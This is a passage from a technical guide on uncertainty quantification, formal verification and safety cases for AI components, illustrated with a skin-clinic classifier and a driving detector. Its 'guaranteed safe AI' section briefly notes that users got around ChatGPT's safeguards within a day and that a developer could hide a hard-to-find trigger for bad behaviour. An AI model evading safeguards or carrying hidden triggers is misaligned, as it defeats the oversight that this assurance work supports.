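Jeary and colleagues (2024) use a verifier instead, in a method they call verifiably robust conformal prediction. For the photograph that arrives, the verifier computes the lowest score each diagnosis could have on any image within the allowed distance. The new set includes every diagnosis whose lowest score is at or below the usual threshold. Because the unaltered photograph is one of those images, the new set contains the right diagnosis whenever the ordinary set for the unaltered photograph would have. Coverage is therefore at least as high as before.

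To be included in the clinic's 99% sets, a diagnosis needs a softmax score of at least 8%. Basal cell carcinoma scored 3% on the hard image. If tampering could have lowered that score from 9%, it is added to the set, which then lists four of the five diagnoses.

This version runs the verifier for every patient. The engineer can instead run it once on each of the 1,000 calibration photographs, find the highest score that tampering could give the right diagnosis, and take the threshold from those 1,000 values. The right diagnosis for an altered new photograph scores no higher than that photograph's own worst case, which is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration values, so coverage holds again. In both versions, loose bounds make the sets larger but don't invalidate them. More recently, Massena and colleagues (2025) used networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, so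 the bounds take little computation.

### Verifying a Bayesian network

Wicker and colleagues (2020) bound the probability that a network drawn from a Bayesian neural network's posterior fails on at least one input in the region. They do this by giving ranges to the weights as well as the inputs.

Suppose a model has one weight *w* and outputs *wx*, where *x* is between 1 and 2, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.5. The posterior for *w* is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. If *w* is between 0.6 and 1.4, the output is between 0.6 and 2.8, so it is always safe. The posterior gives this range of weights a probability of 95.4%, so the failure probability is at most 4.6%. Adding the weights from 1.4 to 1.8, which are also safe, lowers the bound to 2.3%, compared with an exact failure probability of 0.6%.

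The ranges have to be wider when there are more weights. For 1,000 independent weights to all lie within their ranges with 95% probability, each range must extend about four standard deviations on both sides, which loosens the output bounds. Any error in the approximate posterior also carries over to the result.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner and Kaulen's competition best shows what verification tools can currently do. Thirteen tools ran on rented cloud machines, most with a single graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

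| Problem | Parameters per network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16, a 2014 design, is the largest network on the list. Some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel, others to all 150,528 input values. The much smaller transformers were harder because their layers involve more complicated functions. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that verifiers were limited in either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that could change.

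The proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong or unsupported result, and the winner received one of these penalties. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it had ten penalties elsewhere, and the designers of those 200 problems warn that the problems may not expose faulty verifiers. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that separate software can check.

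The National Academies concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They relied on the 2023 competition and named verifying VGG16 when many pixels change as an open challenge. The winner has since solved the VGG16 problems, but the conclusion about foundation models still holds. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. Yet *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies only the attention in GPT-2's early layers, taking about one second per sample for the first layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also verify language models one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a whole model.

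A further problem with text is defining the region of inputs that a proof should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Ladner and Althoff define a smaller region by allowing synonyms for each word. Five options for each of ten words give almost 10 million sentences, and they enclose these in one continuous region of the numbers that represent the words. But in 21% of their tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next word, so in those cases even a faster verifier could not prove that the prediction stays the same.

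### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from a network's output to its effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

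For the clinic's booking agent, the specification might be that no patient with a suspected melanoma waits more than two weeks. The world model would describe how referrals arrive, how many patients each dermatologist can see and how often people cancel. The verifier might prove that the agent breaks the two-week limit for at most 1 patient in 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't support high confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find.

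The obvious objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model. The clinic's model may leave out patients who never receive their appointment letter. If the engineer is 99% sure that the model covers everything relevant, then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le 0.01\% + 1\% = 1.01\%$$

and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model, so a stronger proof would barely help.

Dalrymple and colleagues build a partial answer into their definition. The world model should include every relevant effect and, where feasible, overstate what could go wrong. It can also be a set of models, which allows for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. They add that tests also rely on strong assumptions, especially that test conditions resemble actual use. This reply is fair for known uncertainties. The clinic can allow for letters that take one to ten days, but it can't overstate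 a problem that nobody has thought of. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, records the concern that overstating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

Researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They judged that such methods are not yet practical for frontier systems and can't give strong assurances about their behaviour, but they still support the research, including proofs about the code that AI systems write and the software that contains them. The containing software is a more realistic target, because a proof that the booking program rejects every command to delete a record holds no matter what the agent's language model does.

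### When a proof is worth its price

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers can write down what the advice should be over whole ranges of them. Three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, although some had originally taken days. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Random testing could easily miss a violation confined to a small region. A proof is also useful when an attacker picks the inputs, because the failure rate on ordinary cases then means little.

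The clinic's main risk is that its classifier errs on ordinary lesions that look ambiguous, and nobody can write a formula for what a melanoma looks like. The National Academies note that real changes, such as different weather for a self-driving car, often don't correspond to simple changes in pixels. A proof about 1% changes in brightness would not have prevented any of the classifier's 50 errors on unaltered test photographs, whereas the 6.3% bound on its error rate covers errors from every cause. So the clinic should spend its money on confirmed diagnoses first, and use formal proofs for the programs that file those diagnoses and limit what the agent can do.

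## From component estimates to a claim about the system

A patient's diagnosis depends on more than the classifier. Suppose one program at the clinic crops each photograph to the lesion, and another removes hair from the picture before the classifier processes it. The engineer has a guarantee for each program and wants one for the two programs together.

### Adding up the failures of the parts

Let *A* be the event that the cutting program spoils a photograph and *B* the event that the hair remover does. Then

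$$P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are related, because the sum counts a photograph twice if both programs spoil it. Suppose tests of each program show, with 97.5% confidence, that it fails on at most 1% of photographs. We can then be 95% confident that both limits hold, and therefore that the two programs together spoil at most 2% of photographs, or 2,000 a year.

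Adding bounds in this way wastes test data. By the binomial formula, each 1% bound at 97.5% confidence requires 368 photographs without a failure. If the engineer runs the same 368 photographs through both programs, the pair has also handled 368 without a failure, which gives a direct 95% bound of 0.8% for the pair instead of 2%. With ten programs, keeping the overall bound at 2% with 95% confidence would require a 0.2% bound at 99.5% confidence for each program, or about 2,650 photographs without a failure. Testing the whole system usually needs less data. The union bound is useful when suppliers test their parts separately, or when the clinic replaces one part and wants to keep the evidence for the others.

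The sum also covers only failures of individual parts. The hair remover might erase every hair, as specified, along with thin dark streaks that the classifier needs to recognise a melanoma. The diagnosis is then wrong even though every part works as its developers intended. Bensalem and colleagues warn that studying an AI component in isolation can miss such interactions. They propose analysing and testing the whole system before examining its AI components in detail, and they list how guarantees carry over from components to systems as a research problem. If the clinic's 1,000 test photographs went through both programs first, the 6.3% bound on the clinic's error rate already includes any errors that the programs cause.

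### Two detectors that miss the same case

Unlike a chain of programs, which can fail if any one of them fails, a redundant system should fail only if all its programs do. Suppose the clinic buys a second melanoma detector and refers a patient if either detector raises an alarm. Each misses 1% of melanomas. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of melanomas get past both (1% × 1%). Without independence, the rates guarantee only that at most 1% do, since the second detector may miss exactly the same melanomas as the first.

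Detectors from different suppliers can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 5% of melanomas have almost no pigment. Each detector misses 18% of these and 0.1% of the rest, which comes to about 1% overall. Even if the detectors' errors are unrelated within each group, both miss

$$0.05 \times 0.18^2 + 0.95 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.16\%$$

of melanomas, 16 times the figure for full independence. With 3,000 melanomas a year, that is about five missed cancers a year instead of one every three years.

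To support the 0.01% claim directly, the engineer has to run both detectors on the same confirmed melanomas and count joint misses. By the rule of three, the engineer needs 30,000 melanomas without a joint miss, which is ten years of the clinic's cases. For a claim of 0.1%, 3,000 are enough. The engineer could instead test the second detector only on melanomas that the first one missed. If it detects 36 out of 36, the engineer can say with 97.5% confidence that it misses at most 10% of such melanomas. Multiplying this by a 1% limit on the first detector's miss rate gives a limit of 0.1% on joint misses. But if the first detector misses 1% of melanomas, collecting those 36 cases takes about 3,600 melanomas, more than the 3,000 needed for the direct test.

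An experiment with traffic signs shows that errors can be far from independent, although it concerns successive images rather than two detectors. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used a network that misread 7.89% of images taken as a car approached a sign. They combined its readings of each sign by majority vote. If ten images each had that error rate independently, the vote would be wrong about 0.05% of the time. The actual error rate after ten images was 3.69%. A dirty lens or fog affects all the images of a sign, so the errors tend to occur together.

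### Uncertainty wrappers

Both the detectors and the traffic sign network have error rates that depend on conditions, which a single overall bound does not show. An uncertainty wrapper is an outer layer that estimates how likely a model's current answer is to be wrong under the current conditions. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the method with traffic sign recognition as their example. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so it works with any model. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its parts, which work as follows:

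1. Engineers define the intended scope, such as roads in Germany. A scope check estimates the chance that the car is outside it, for instance from its GPS position.
2. They list factors that make signs hard to read, such as rain or a dirty lens, and measure each one with a sensor or another network.
3. A decision tree learns which combinations of factors lead to errors. It divides the cases into groups with similar error rates, called leaves.
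4. On fresh data that represent the intended scope, the engineers count the errors in each leaf and compute an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. In use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image and combines its bound with the result of the scope check.

A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives example figures at 99.99% confidence. For a speed limit sign in Mannheim, the error bound is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain. For a sign in New York, outside the scope, it is 100%. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* assumes that the answer there is always wrong. If *s* is the chance of being outside the scope and *q* the bound for the leaf, then

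$$P(\text{wrong}) \le 1-(1-s)(1-q)$$

With a 1% chance of being outside the scope, the bound in rain rises from 1.7% to 2.7%.

The leaf bounds are calculated from counted errors, but *s* is harder to justify. Checking a GPS boundary is simpler than detecting a new sign design. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) statistically compares training data with operating data, also using German traffic signs. This comparison can show that the data have changed, but it can't guarantee that the wrapper will detect every unfamiliar sign. Groß and colleagues used only images from within the scope, so their results don't test this part of the wrapper.

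Small leaves also limit how low the wrapper's error bounds can be. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images per leaf and used a confidence level of 99.9%. With 200 images and no errors, the bound is still 3.4%. Reaching the poster's 0.2% would take about 4,600 images without an error in that leaf alone. With 50 leaves at 99.9% each, the engineer can be only 95% confident that all the bounds hold.

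In the experiment, the wrapper also used the history of each sign, such as how many earlier images agreed with the current answer. It could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The lowest bound from a wrapper that rated single images was more than twice as high and covered just over half as many cases. The table compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty of the majority vote. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of an error and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

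| Estimate for the majority vote | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates for all images so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Use the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.0588 | Almost 0 |
| Wrapper with history | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gives a better Brier score than using the highest one, but it is by far the most overconfident method. A safety engineer who compared only Brier scores would choose multiplication over the safer method.

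The 99.9% confidence level may be too optimistic because calibration images made from the same series of photographs are not independent. The researchers started with 392 series and altered each one to simulate 28 combinations of weather, light and other conditions.

Another drawback is that the estimate can jump. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector whose estimated uncertainty changes sharply when the distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried five smoother alternatives to a single tree. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising, but they are harder to interpret and take more computation.

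An uncertainty wrapper bounds the chance that a single answer is wrong, which conformal prediction does not do. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) reports that the wrapper gave more reliable estimates for single answers. For prediction sets, combining the two methods adapted best to the difficulty of each case and came closest to conditional coverage.

The skin clinic could build a wrapper with blur, hair and camera type as factors, and a scope check that refers children or photographs of the eye. If its 1,000 labelled photographs were split equally among five leaves and the classifier made no errors, the error bound that holds in all leaves with 95% confidence would be 2.3%, and any errors would raise it. The clinic would need many more labels to separate good conditions from very good ones.

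### Contracts that change with field data

Engineers calibrate a wrapper before release. For safety-relevant components, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose CUBICS, which keeps updating its estimates from field data. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs but its outputs don't control anything. CUBICS divides the conditions of use into situations, such as "rainy, night". Each component has a contract consisting of assumptions about how likely each situation is and a guarantee for each situation.

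CUBICS expresses each guarantee as an opinion in subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that records how much evidence supports them. After *r* successes and *f* failures, the opinion consists of

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+f+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{f}{r+f+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+f+2}$$

which add up to one. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, usually half. With no data, uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50%.

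When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. Suppose the system puts the chance of clear weather at 80% and of fog at 20%, and the detector misses a person. CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog. This is simple, but it makes the situations look more alike than they are, because a miss is itself evidence of fog. If the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, Bayes' rule would assign about 0.35 of the miss to fog.

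Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a YOLOv12 road-object detector, using photographs from a public driving dataset. The table shows the results for people. The last column adds a 95% lower bound from the binomial formula for comparison.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty | Binomial lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 65% |
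| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 64% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 | 54% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 | 9% |

The overall detection rate of 65% does not show how poor the result is in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a situation that needs more data, but the 22 people in fog are already fairly strong evidence of a real weakness, since the 95% upper bound on their detection rate is 42%, well below the overall rate. However, that bound assumes the cases are independent, and several of the 22 may appear in the same photograph.

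The binomial bounds are frequentist, so they don't require a prior. CUBICS is Bayesian and starts from a prior that treats every detection rate as equally likely. Given the data on the 22 people in fog, there is a 95% probability that the detection rate in fog is above 12%, but only if that prior is reasonable. With a more pessimistic or optimistic prior, the expected rate in fog ranges from 22% to 28%, while the rate for clear days hardly changes.

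With very little data, the estimate comes mostly from the prior, so an engineer who needs a guarantee should not use it on its own. The collection contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. From this one miss, CUBICS puts the expected detection rate at 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues contrast this with a frequentist detection rate of 0%, which they call overconfident. Their criticism is fair for the raw rate but not for a frequentist bound, which would allow any rate up to 95%.

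CUBICS combines the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, the result has the same expected rate as the pooled data but 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for rare situations and for not knowing exactly how common they are. It still can't account for situations that nobody listed. The number of situations also multiplies with each added factor, and old evidence counts as much as new evidence even if the detector's performance has drifted.

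In principle, a road-object detector's guarantee could support an assumption in the contract of the planner that uses the detector's output. Herd and colleagues leave such combinations to future work, so CUBICS does not yet produce a claim about a whole vehicle.

### Using the estimates while the system runs

A system can also respond to an uncertainty estimate by acting more cautiously. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that follows another. The safe gap depends on how quickly the car in front can stop, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. A model estimates that friction, and an estimate that is too low is dangerous because the car in front may stop sooner than expected.

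At 90 km/h, the front car needs about 64 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.5 and about 32 metres if it is 1.0. A controller that relies on an estimate of 0.5 therefore keeps a gap 32 metres shorter than one that assumes a worst case of 1.0. It has two ways to deal with doubt:

- **Replace the estimate.** If the chance that 0.5 is too low exceeds a set limit, the controller uses the worst case, 1.0.
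- **Widen the margin.** The controller uses the lowest friction value whose chance of being too low is within the limit. If that is 0.7, the gap is still about 14 metres shorter than in the worst case.

The limit can also vary with the situation, since a collision at low speed does less harm. If several inputs are uncertain, each gets a share of the total limit, as in the union bound. Fixed shares can be wasteful, because one input may not need its share while another just exceeds its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and then choosing a margin for the gap itself. This requires a model of how the inputs affect the gap.

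*When World Models Lie* tests a similar idea on robots and proves a bound. The robot uses a learned model to predict the result of its next action. A safety filter lets the normal controller act if the predicted result looks safe and otherwise switches to a fallback that steers away from danger. To allow for wrong predictions, the filter bases this choice on the least safe state within some distance of the predicted one. It adjusts this distance after each step by adaptive conformal inference, using the difference between the model's prediction and the robot's next observation.

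In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble barely changed, and the filter that relied on it reacted too late to prevent a collision. The new filter relied on measured prediction error, which rose at once, so it engaged the fallback earlier and avoided the obstacle. In tests with a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next-best filter when camera images arrived late.

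The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the allowed distance. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the share of such steps in a run of *T* steps is at most

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

with probability at least 95%, if the run is exchangeable with 100 calibration runs. For a run of 200 steps, that is 38.5%. The bound is loose, and it concerns prediction errors instead of collisions. The paper states plainly that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. The better results in the experiments are evidence that the method works, but the theorem does not prove it.

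### Feedback, and errors that matter

Using the filter can also undermine its guarantee. When it engages the fallback, the robot may reach situations that are absent from the calibration runs, so the new run is no longer exchangeable with them. The same could happen at the clinic if its wrapper prompts patients to retake blurred photographs, because they may use a flash that was not used in the calibration photographs. The engineer should therefore collect calibration photographs with the retake rule in place.

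Feedback also makes a component's average error a poor guide to how the system will behave. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) study an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, a controller steers based on that estimate, and the steering changes the next image. They aim to support the claim that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

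A network that is off by half a metre in every image will probably keep the aircraft within the limit. A network that is exact in 90% of images and off by 5 metres in the remaining 10%, all in a row, has the same average error but could steer the aircraft well past the limit. Asaadi and colleagues therefore model how the aircraft's position changes over time and compute the probability that it is within 2 metres at each moment. This gives a Bayesian estimate that depends on their model and on simulated data. For a frequentist guarantee, the engineer can count whole runs, as for the clinic's agent. If 299 independent taxi runs all succeed, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of future runs under the same conditions will fail.

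A guarantee can also limit the wrong kind of error. Suppose one skin classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, all of them melanomas that it labels harmless, and another is wrong in 2%, all of them harmless lesions that it mistakes for other harmless lesions. The first has the lower error rate, but with 100,000 cases a year it would send 1,000 cancer patients home. Road-object detectors have the same problem. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing one who is far away and mostly hidden.

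Engineers can avoid this by starting from the hazard. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It starts with a collision with a pedestrian and traces the events that could lead to it, including a missed detection and late braking. It then lists the conditions that affect each event. Fog makes detection harder, while a wet road lengthens the braking distance even if the detector works perfectly. A detector that finds pedestrians at 20 metres may therefore leave the car enough room to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one, even though its detection rate is the same on both.

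## Putting the evidence into an assurance case

The clinic's engineer now has error bounds, a referral threshold, a test for odd photographs and a monitor. Before the clinic's board switches the classifier on, someone has to explain why these make it acceptably safe for patients. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

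*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee found that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain then began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their own controls. Its offshore oil, railway and defence industries now use safety cases, as do some US medical device makers.

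### From a top claim to the evidence

The argument is a tree with one claim about the whole system at the top, sub-claims that together imply it below, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. To connect the top claim to a classifier, Dong and colleagues first list the hazards by asking how each function could deviate from its purpose. They then trace which component failures could cause each hazard and set a limit on each component's failure probability.

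An uncertainty guarantee belongs near the bottom. Suppose a test supports the statement "with 99% confidence, the classifier sends home at most 1 melanoma in 15". The binomial formula justifies this only under certain conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call sideclaims. They attach each sideclaim to the step of the argument that needs it, because these conditions are often the main source of doubt. The clinic has three, and each needs its own evidence:

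- The test melanomas are independent draws from those the clinic will see. The evidence is a record of the random draw, and a comparison of the patients' ages and cameras with those of all patients.
- Their diagnoses are right. The evidence is laboratory reports, plus a second pathologist's reading of a random sample.
- Nobody adjusted the classifier or its threshold after seeing the results. The evidence is a dated digital fingerprint of both, made before anyone compared the answers with the diagnoses.

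Without this evidence, the 99% is a correct calculation about an unknown population.

### The clinic's case in full

The board first has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest borrowing the principle from existing regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as whatever it replaces. Suppose general practitioners currently sort the clinic's patients and send home 10% of those with melanoma untreated. The top claim is then that the new service sends home at most 10% of patients with melanoma, or about 300 of 3,000 a year. The old service's 10% is also an estimate. If its true rate was 7%, the new service could meet the limit and still be worse.

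The classifier may call a melanoma harmless without a doctor's review, or a dermatologist may do so after a referral. The board allows the classifier to miss at most 1 melanoma in 15 (200 a year) and the dermatologists at most 1 in 30 (100 a year). If both limits are met, the union bound guarantees that at most 1 in 10 is missed in total. Because the limits are separate, the clinic can replace the classifier and keep the evidence about the dermatologists.

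The old 1,000 photographs helped the engineer choose the 85% threshold, so they can't also serve as the final test. Instead, the classifier runs in shadow mode for twelve weeks while the general practitioners keep making the decisions. In that time the clinic sees about 23,000 patients, 690 of them with melanoma. The engineer draws 600 of the melanomas at random, and separately 1,500 patients for each type of camera, with one photograph per patient. Dermatologists diagnose the cases that the classifier would have referred, without knowing the confirmed diagnosis. The clinic also follows up patients for six months. This delays the release, but without the follow-up, a melanoma that every doctor took for a mole would be missing from the test.

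The board accepts a 5% chance that any statistical claim in the case is false, and the engineer divides it as follows.

| Claim | Test cases | Result needed to pass | Share of the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic answers send home at most 1 melanoma in 15 | 600 melanomas | 25 or fewer sent home | 1% |
| Dermatologists send home at most 1 melanoma in 30 | The same 600 | 10 or fewer sent home | 1% |
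| At most 1.5% of automatic answers on dermatoscope images are wrong | 1,260 answered cases | 9 or fewer wrong | 1% |
| At most 5% of automatic answers on phone images are wrong | 540 answered cases | 15 or fewer wrong | 1% |
| All claims made after later recalibrations | New data each time | Stricter each time | 1% |

A classifier that breaks one of these limits would pass the corresponding test at most 1% of the time. The chance of at least one such false pass is no more than the sum of the individual chances, even though two of the tests use the same melanomas.

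The engineer also has to consider the chance that a good classifier fails the test. With 300 melanomas, the first test would allow 10 misses, and a classifier with a true miss rate of 1 in 30 would fail 42% of the time. With 600 melanomas, the same classifier would fail 11% of the time.

Each camera type has its own limit, so the limits still apply if the mix of cameras changes. Other groups are too small to have their own limits. Suppose people with the darkest skin make up 5% of patients. The old data include 50 of them, of whom the classifier would answer 30. Even if it made no errors on those 30, the 99% upper bound on its error rate would be 14%. The board therefore refers everyone in this group to a dermatologist from the start, and the engineer leaves them out of the two camera tests. These patients will wait longer for an answer, which is unfair to them, but the dermatologists' diagnoses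 will soon provide enough labels to test the group properly.

**Unfamiliar photographs.** The clinic refers any photograph with a conformal p-value of 0.005 or less, which flags about 500 ordinary patients a year. The case includes no claim about how many new diseases this catches, because no such guarantee exists. It lists this gap as a remaining doubt, with the estimate of 50 patients a year who have a new disease and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

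**Workload.** The threshold produces 40,000 referrals a year. The group rule adds about 3,000 and the test for unfamiliar photographs about 300. Eight dermatologists can see 44,000 patients a year, only about 700 more than the total. This claim uses none of the 5%, because anyone can count the referrals each day.

**Monitoring.** Every day, staff confirm the diagnoses for ten randomly chosen automatic answers from each camera type, and the engineer runs one betting test for each type. To keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5% across two tests and repeated restarts, the engineer sets each test's first alarm threshold at a wealth of 80. This 5% is separate from the other 5%, because a false alarm takes staff time but makes no claim false. If the error rate on phone images rose to 10%, the alarm would sound after about 210 labelled cases, or three weeks.

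Missed melanomas are much harder to monitor. If their rate among automatic answers rose to twice the highest rate allowed, even the best bet would need about 3,400 random labels to detect it, which would take almost half a year at 20 a day. The clinic therefore asks hospitals to report every melanoma they find in patients the clinic sent home. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, call such outcome counts lagging indicators, and the clinic also needs leading indicators, which give early warning.

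**Recalibration.** When an alarm sounds, the lead dermatologist stops automatic answers for that camera on the same day. For phones, this affects almost 50 patients a day. The dermatologists can't take on that many more, so the general practitioners sort them as before. The engineer may choose a new threshold but has to repeat all four tests on fresh data. From the reserved risk, the first recalibration gets 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, so the total never exceeds 1%. Splitting the first 0.5% equally among the four tests leaves 0.125% for each, which lowers the number of melanomas the classifier may send home from 25 to 22 out of 600.

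### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should be able to recompute every guarantee from the written record. The table lists what the record needs.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients, cameras and body sites covered, and groups always referred |
| Acceptable harm | The limit, who set it, and the data on the old service |
| Each guarantee | Quantity bounded, cases averaged over, confidence level, assumptions, and raw counts of cases and errors |
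| Error budgets | How much harm each part may cause, and each claim's share of the 5% |
| Origin of the data | Dates, sites, method of sampling, photographs per patient, and who confirmed the diagnoses |
| Versions | Dated fingerprints of the model and thresholds, and every earlier test, including failures |
| Group results | Cases and errors in each group, and groups too small to test |
| Remaining doubts | What could still go wrong, and who accepted it |
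| Monitoring | Daily sample, alarm level, expected delay, responsible person and deputy, and fallback staff |
| Changes | Past alarms, recalibrations, and the reserved risk still left |

A missing confidence level is the easiest weakness to spot. A claim of "98% accurate" could mean 49 right answers out of 50 or 980 out of 1,000. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9% in the first case and 3% in the second. In *Uncertainty quantification in trustworthy AI*, Levene and Wooldridge of Britain's National Physical Laboratory restate the measurement science rule that a result without a stated uncertainty is incomplete.

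Calibration data of unknown origin are worse, because a larger sample doesn't help. If a supplier bought its images from a dealer who can't say how the patients were chosen, nobody can argue that those patients resemble the clinic's. The reviewer should then treat the result as a laboratory test and ask for a new sample from the clinic.

Dates show whether anyone changed a threshold after testing. Suppose the classifier sends home 27 of the 600 melanomas and fails the test. The engineer raises the threshold a little and runs the same 600 again, and this time the classifier sends home 24. The second run looks like a pass, but the 1% limit no longer holds. A reviewer who sees only the final report can't detect this, so the record must include failed tests.

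The reviewer should ask who receives an alarm at night or during a holiday, and whether that person may stop the system without further permission. If nobody can answer, the monitor's mathematical guarantee is of little use to patients. Rehearsing the response to an alarm gives better evidence that these arrangements work than an organisation chart does.

### Confidence in the argument itself

The 5% covers bad luck in sampling, but the case can also fail because an assumption is wrong. Suppose the board is 95% sure that the twelve weeks represent the whole year, 97% sure that the diagnoses are correct, and 98% sure that the tested software is the software in use. These figures are judgements. Adding the sampling risk to these three doubts gives 5% + 5% + 3% + 2% = 15%, so the board can be at least 85% confident that everything holds, however the risks are related.

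Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this sum, but now advise against it as a general method. In a large argument, the calculated confidence always becomes very low, almost regardless of how good the argument is. Their newer method takes a weighted average of confidence in the sub-claims if each deals with a separate part of the problem. If the sub-claims deal with the same problem in different ways, such as testing a program and also analysing its code, confidence can rise. The method then multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim, so 90% confidence in the sub-claims and 85% in the sideclaim give 76.5%.

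They also give a formula for what the doubt means in practice:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\neg\text{ok}}$$

Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ the risk if it isn't. Suppose 60% of patients with melanoma would be sent home if the clinic's argument were wrong. With 85% confidence in the argument and the 10% limit, the overall risk is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% = 17.5%, well above the limit. The true figure is probably lower, since 10% is an upper limit, but the board can't ignore the second term.

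#### Relying less on the AI

One way to shrink that term is to rely less on the classifier. In their earlier work on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with guards, which are simpler systems that limit what the AI can do. Engineers can assure a simple guard by conventional means, checking that its specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that nothing else in the code can do harm.

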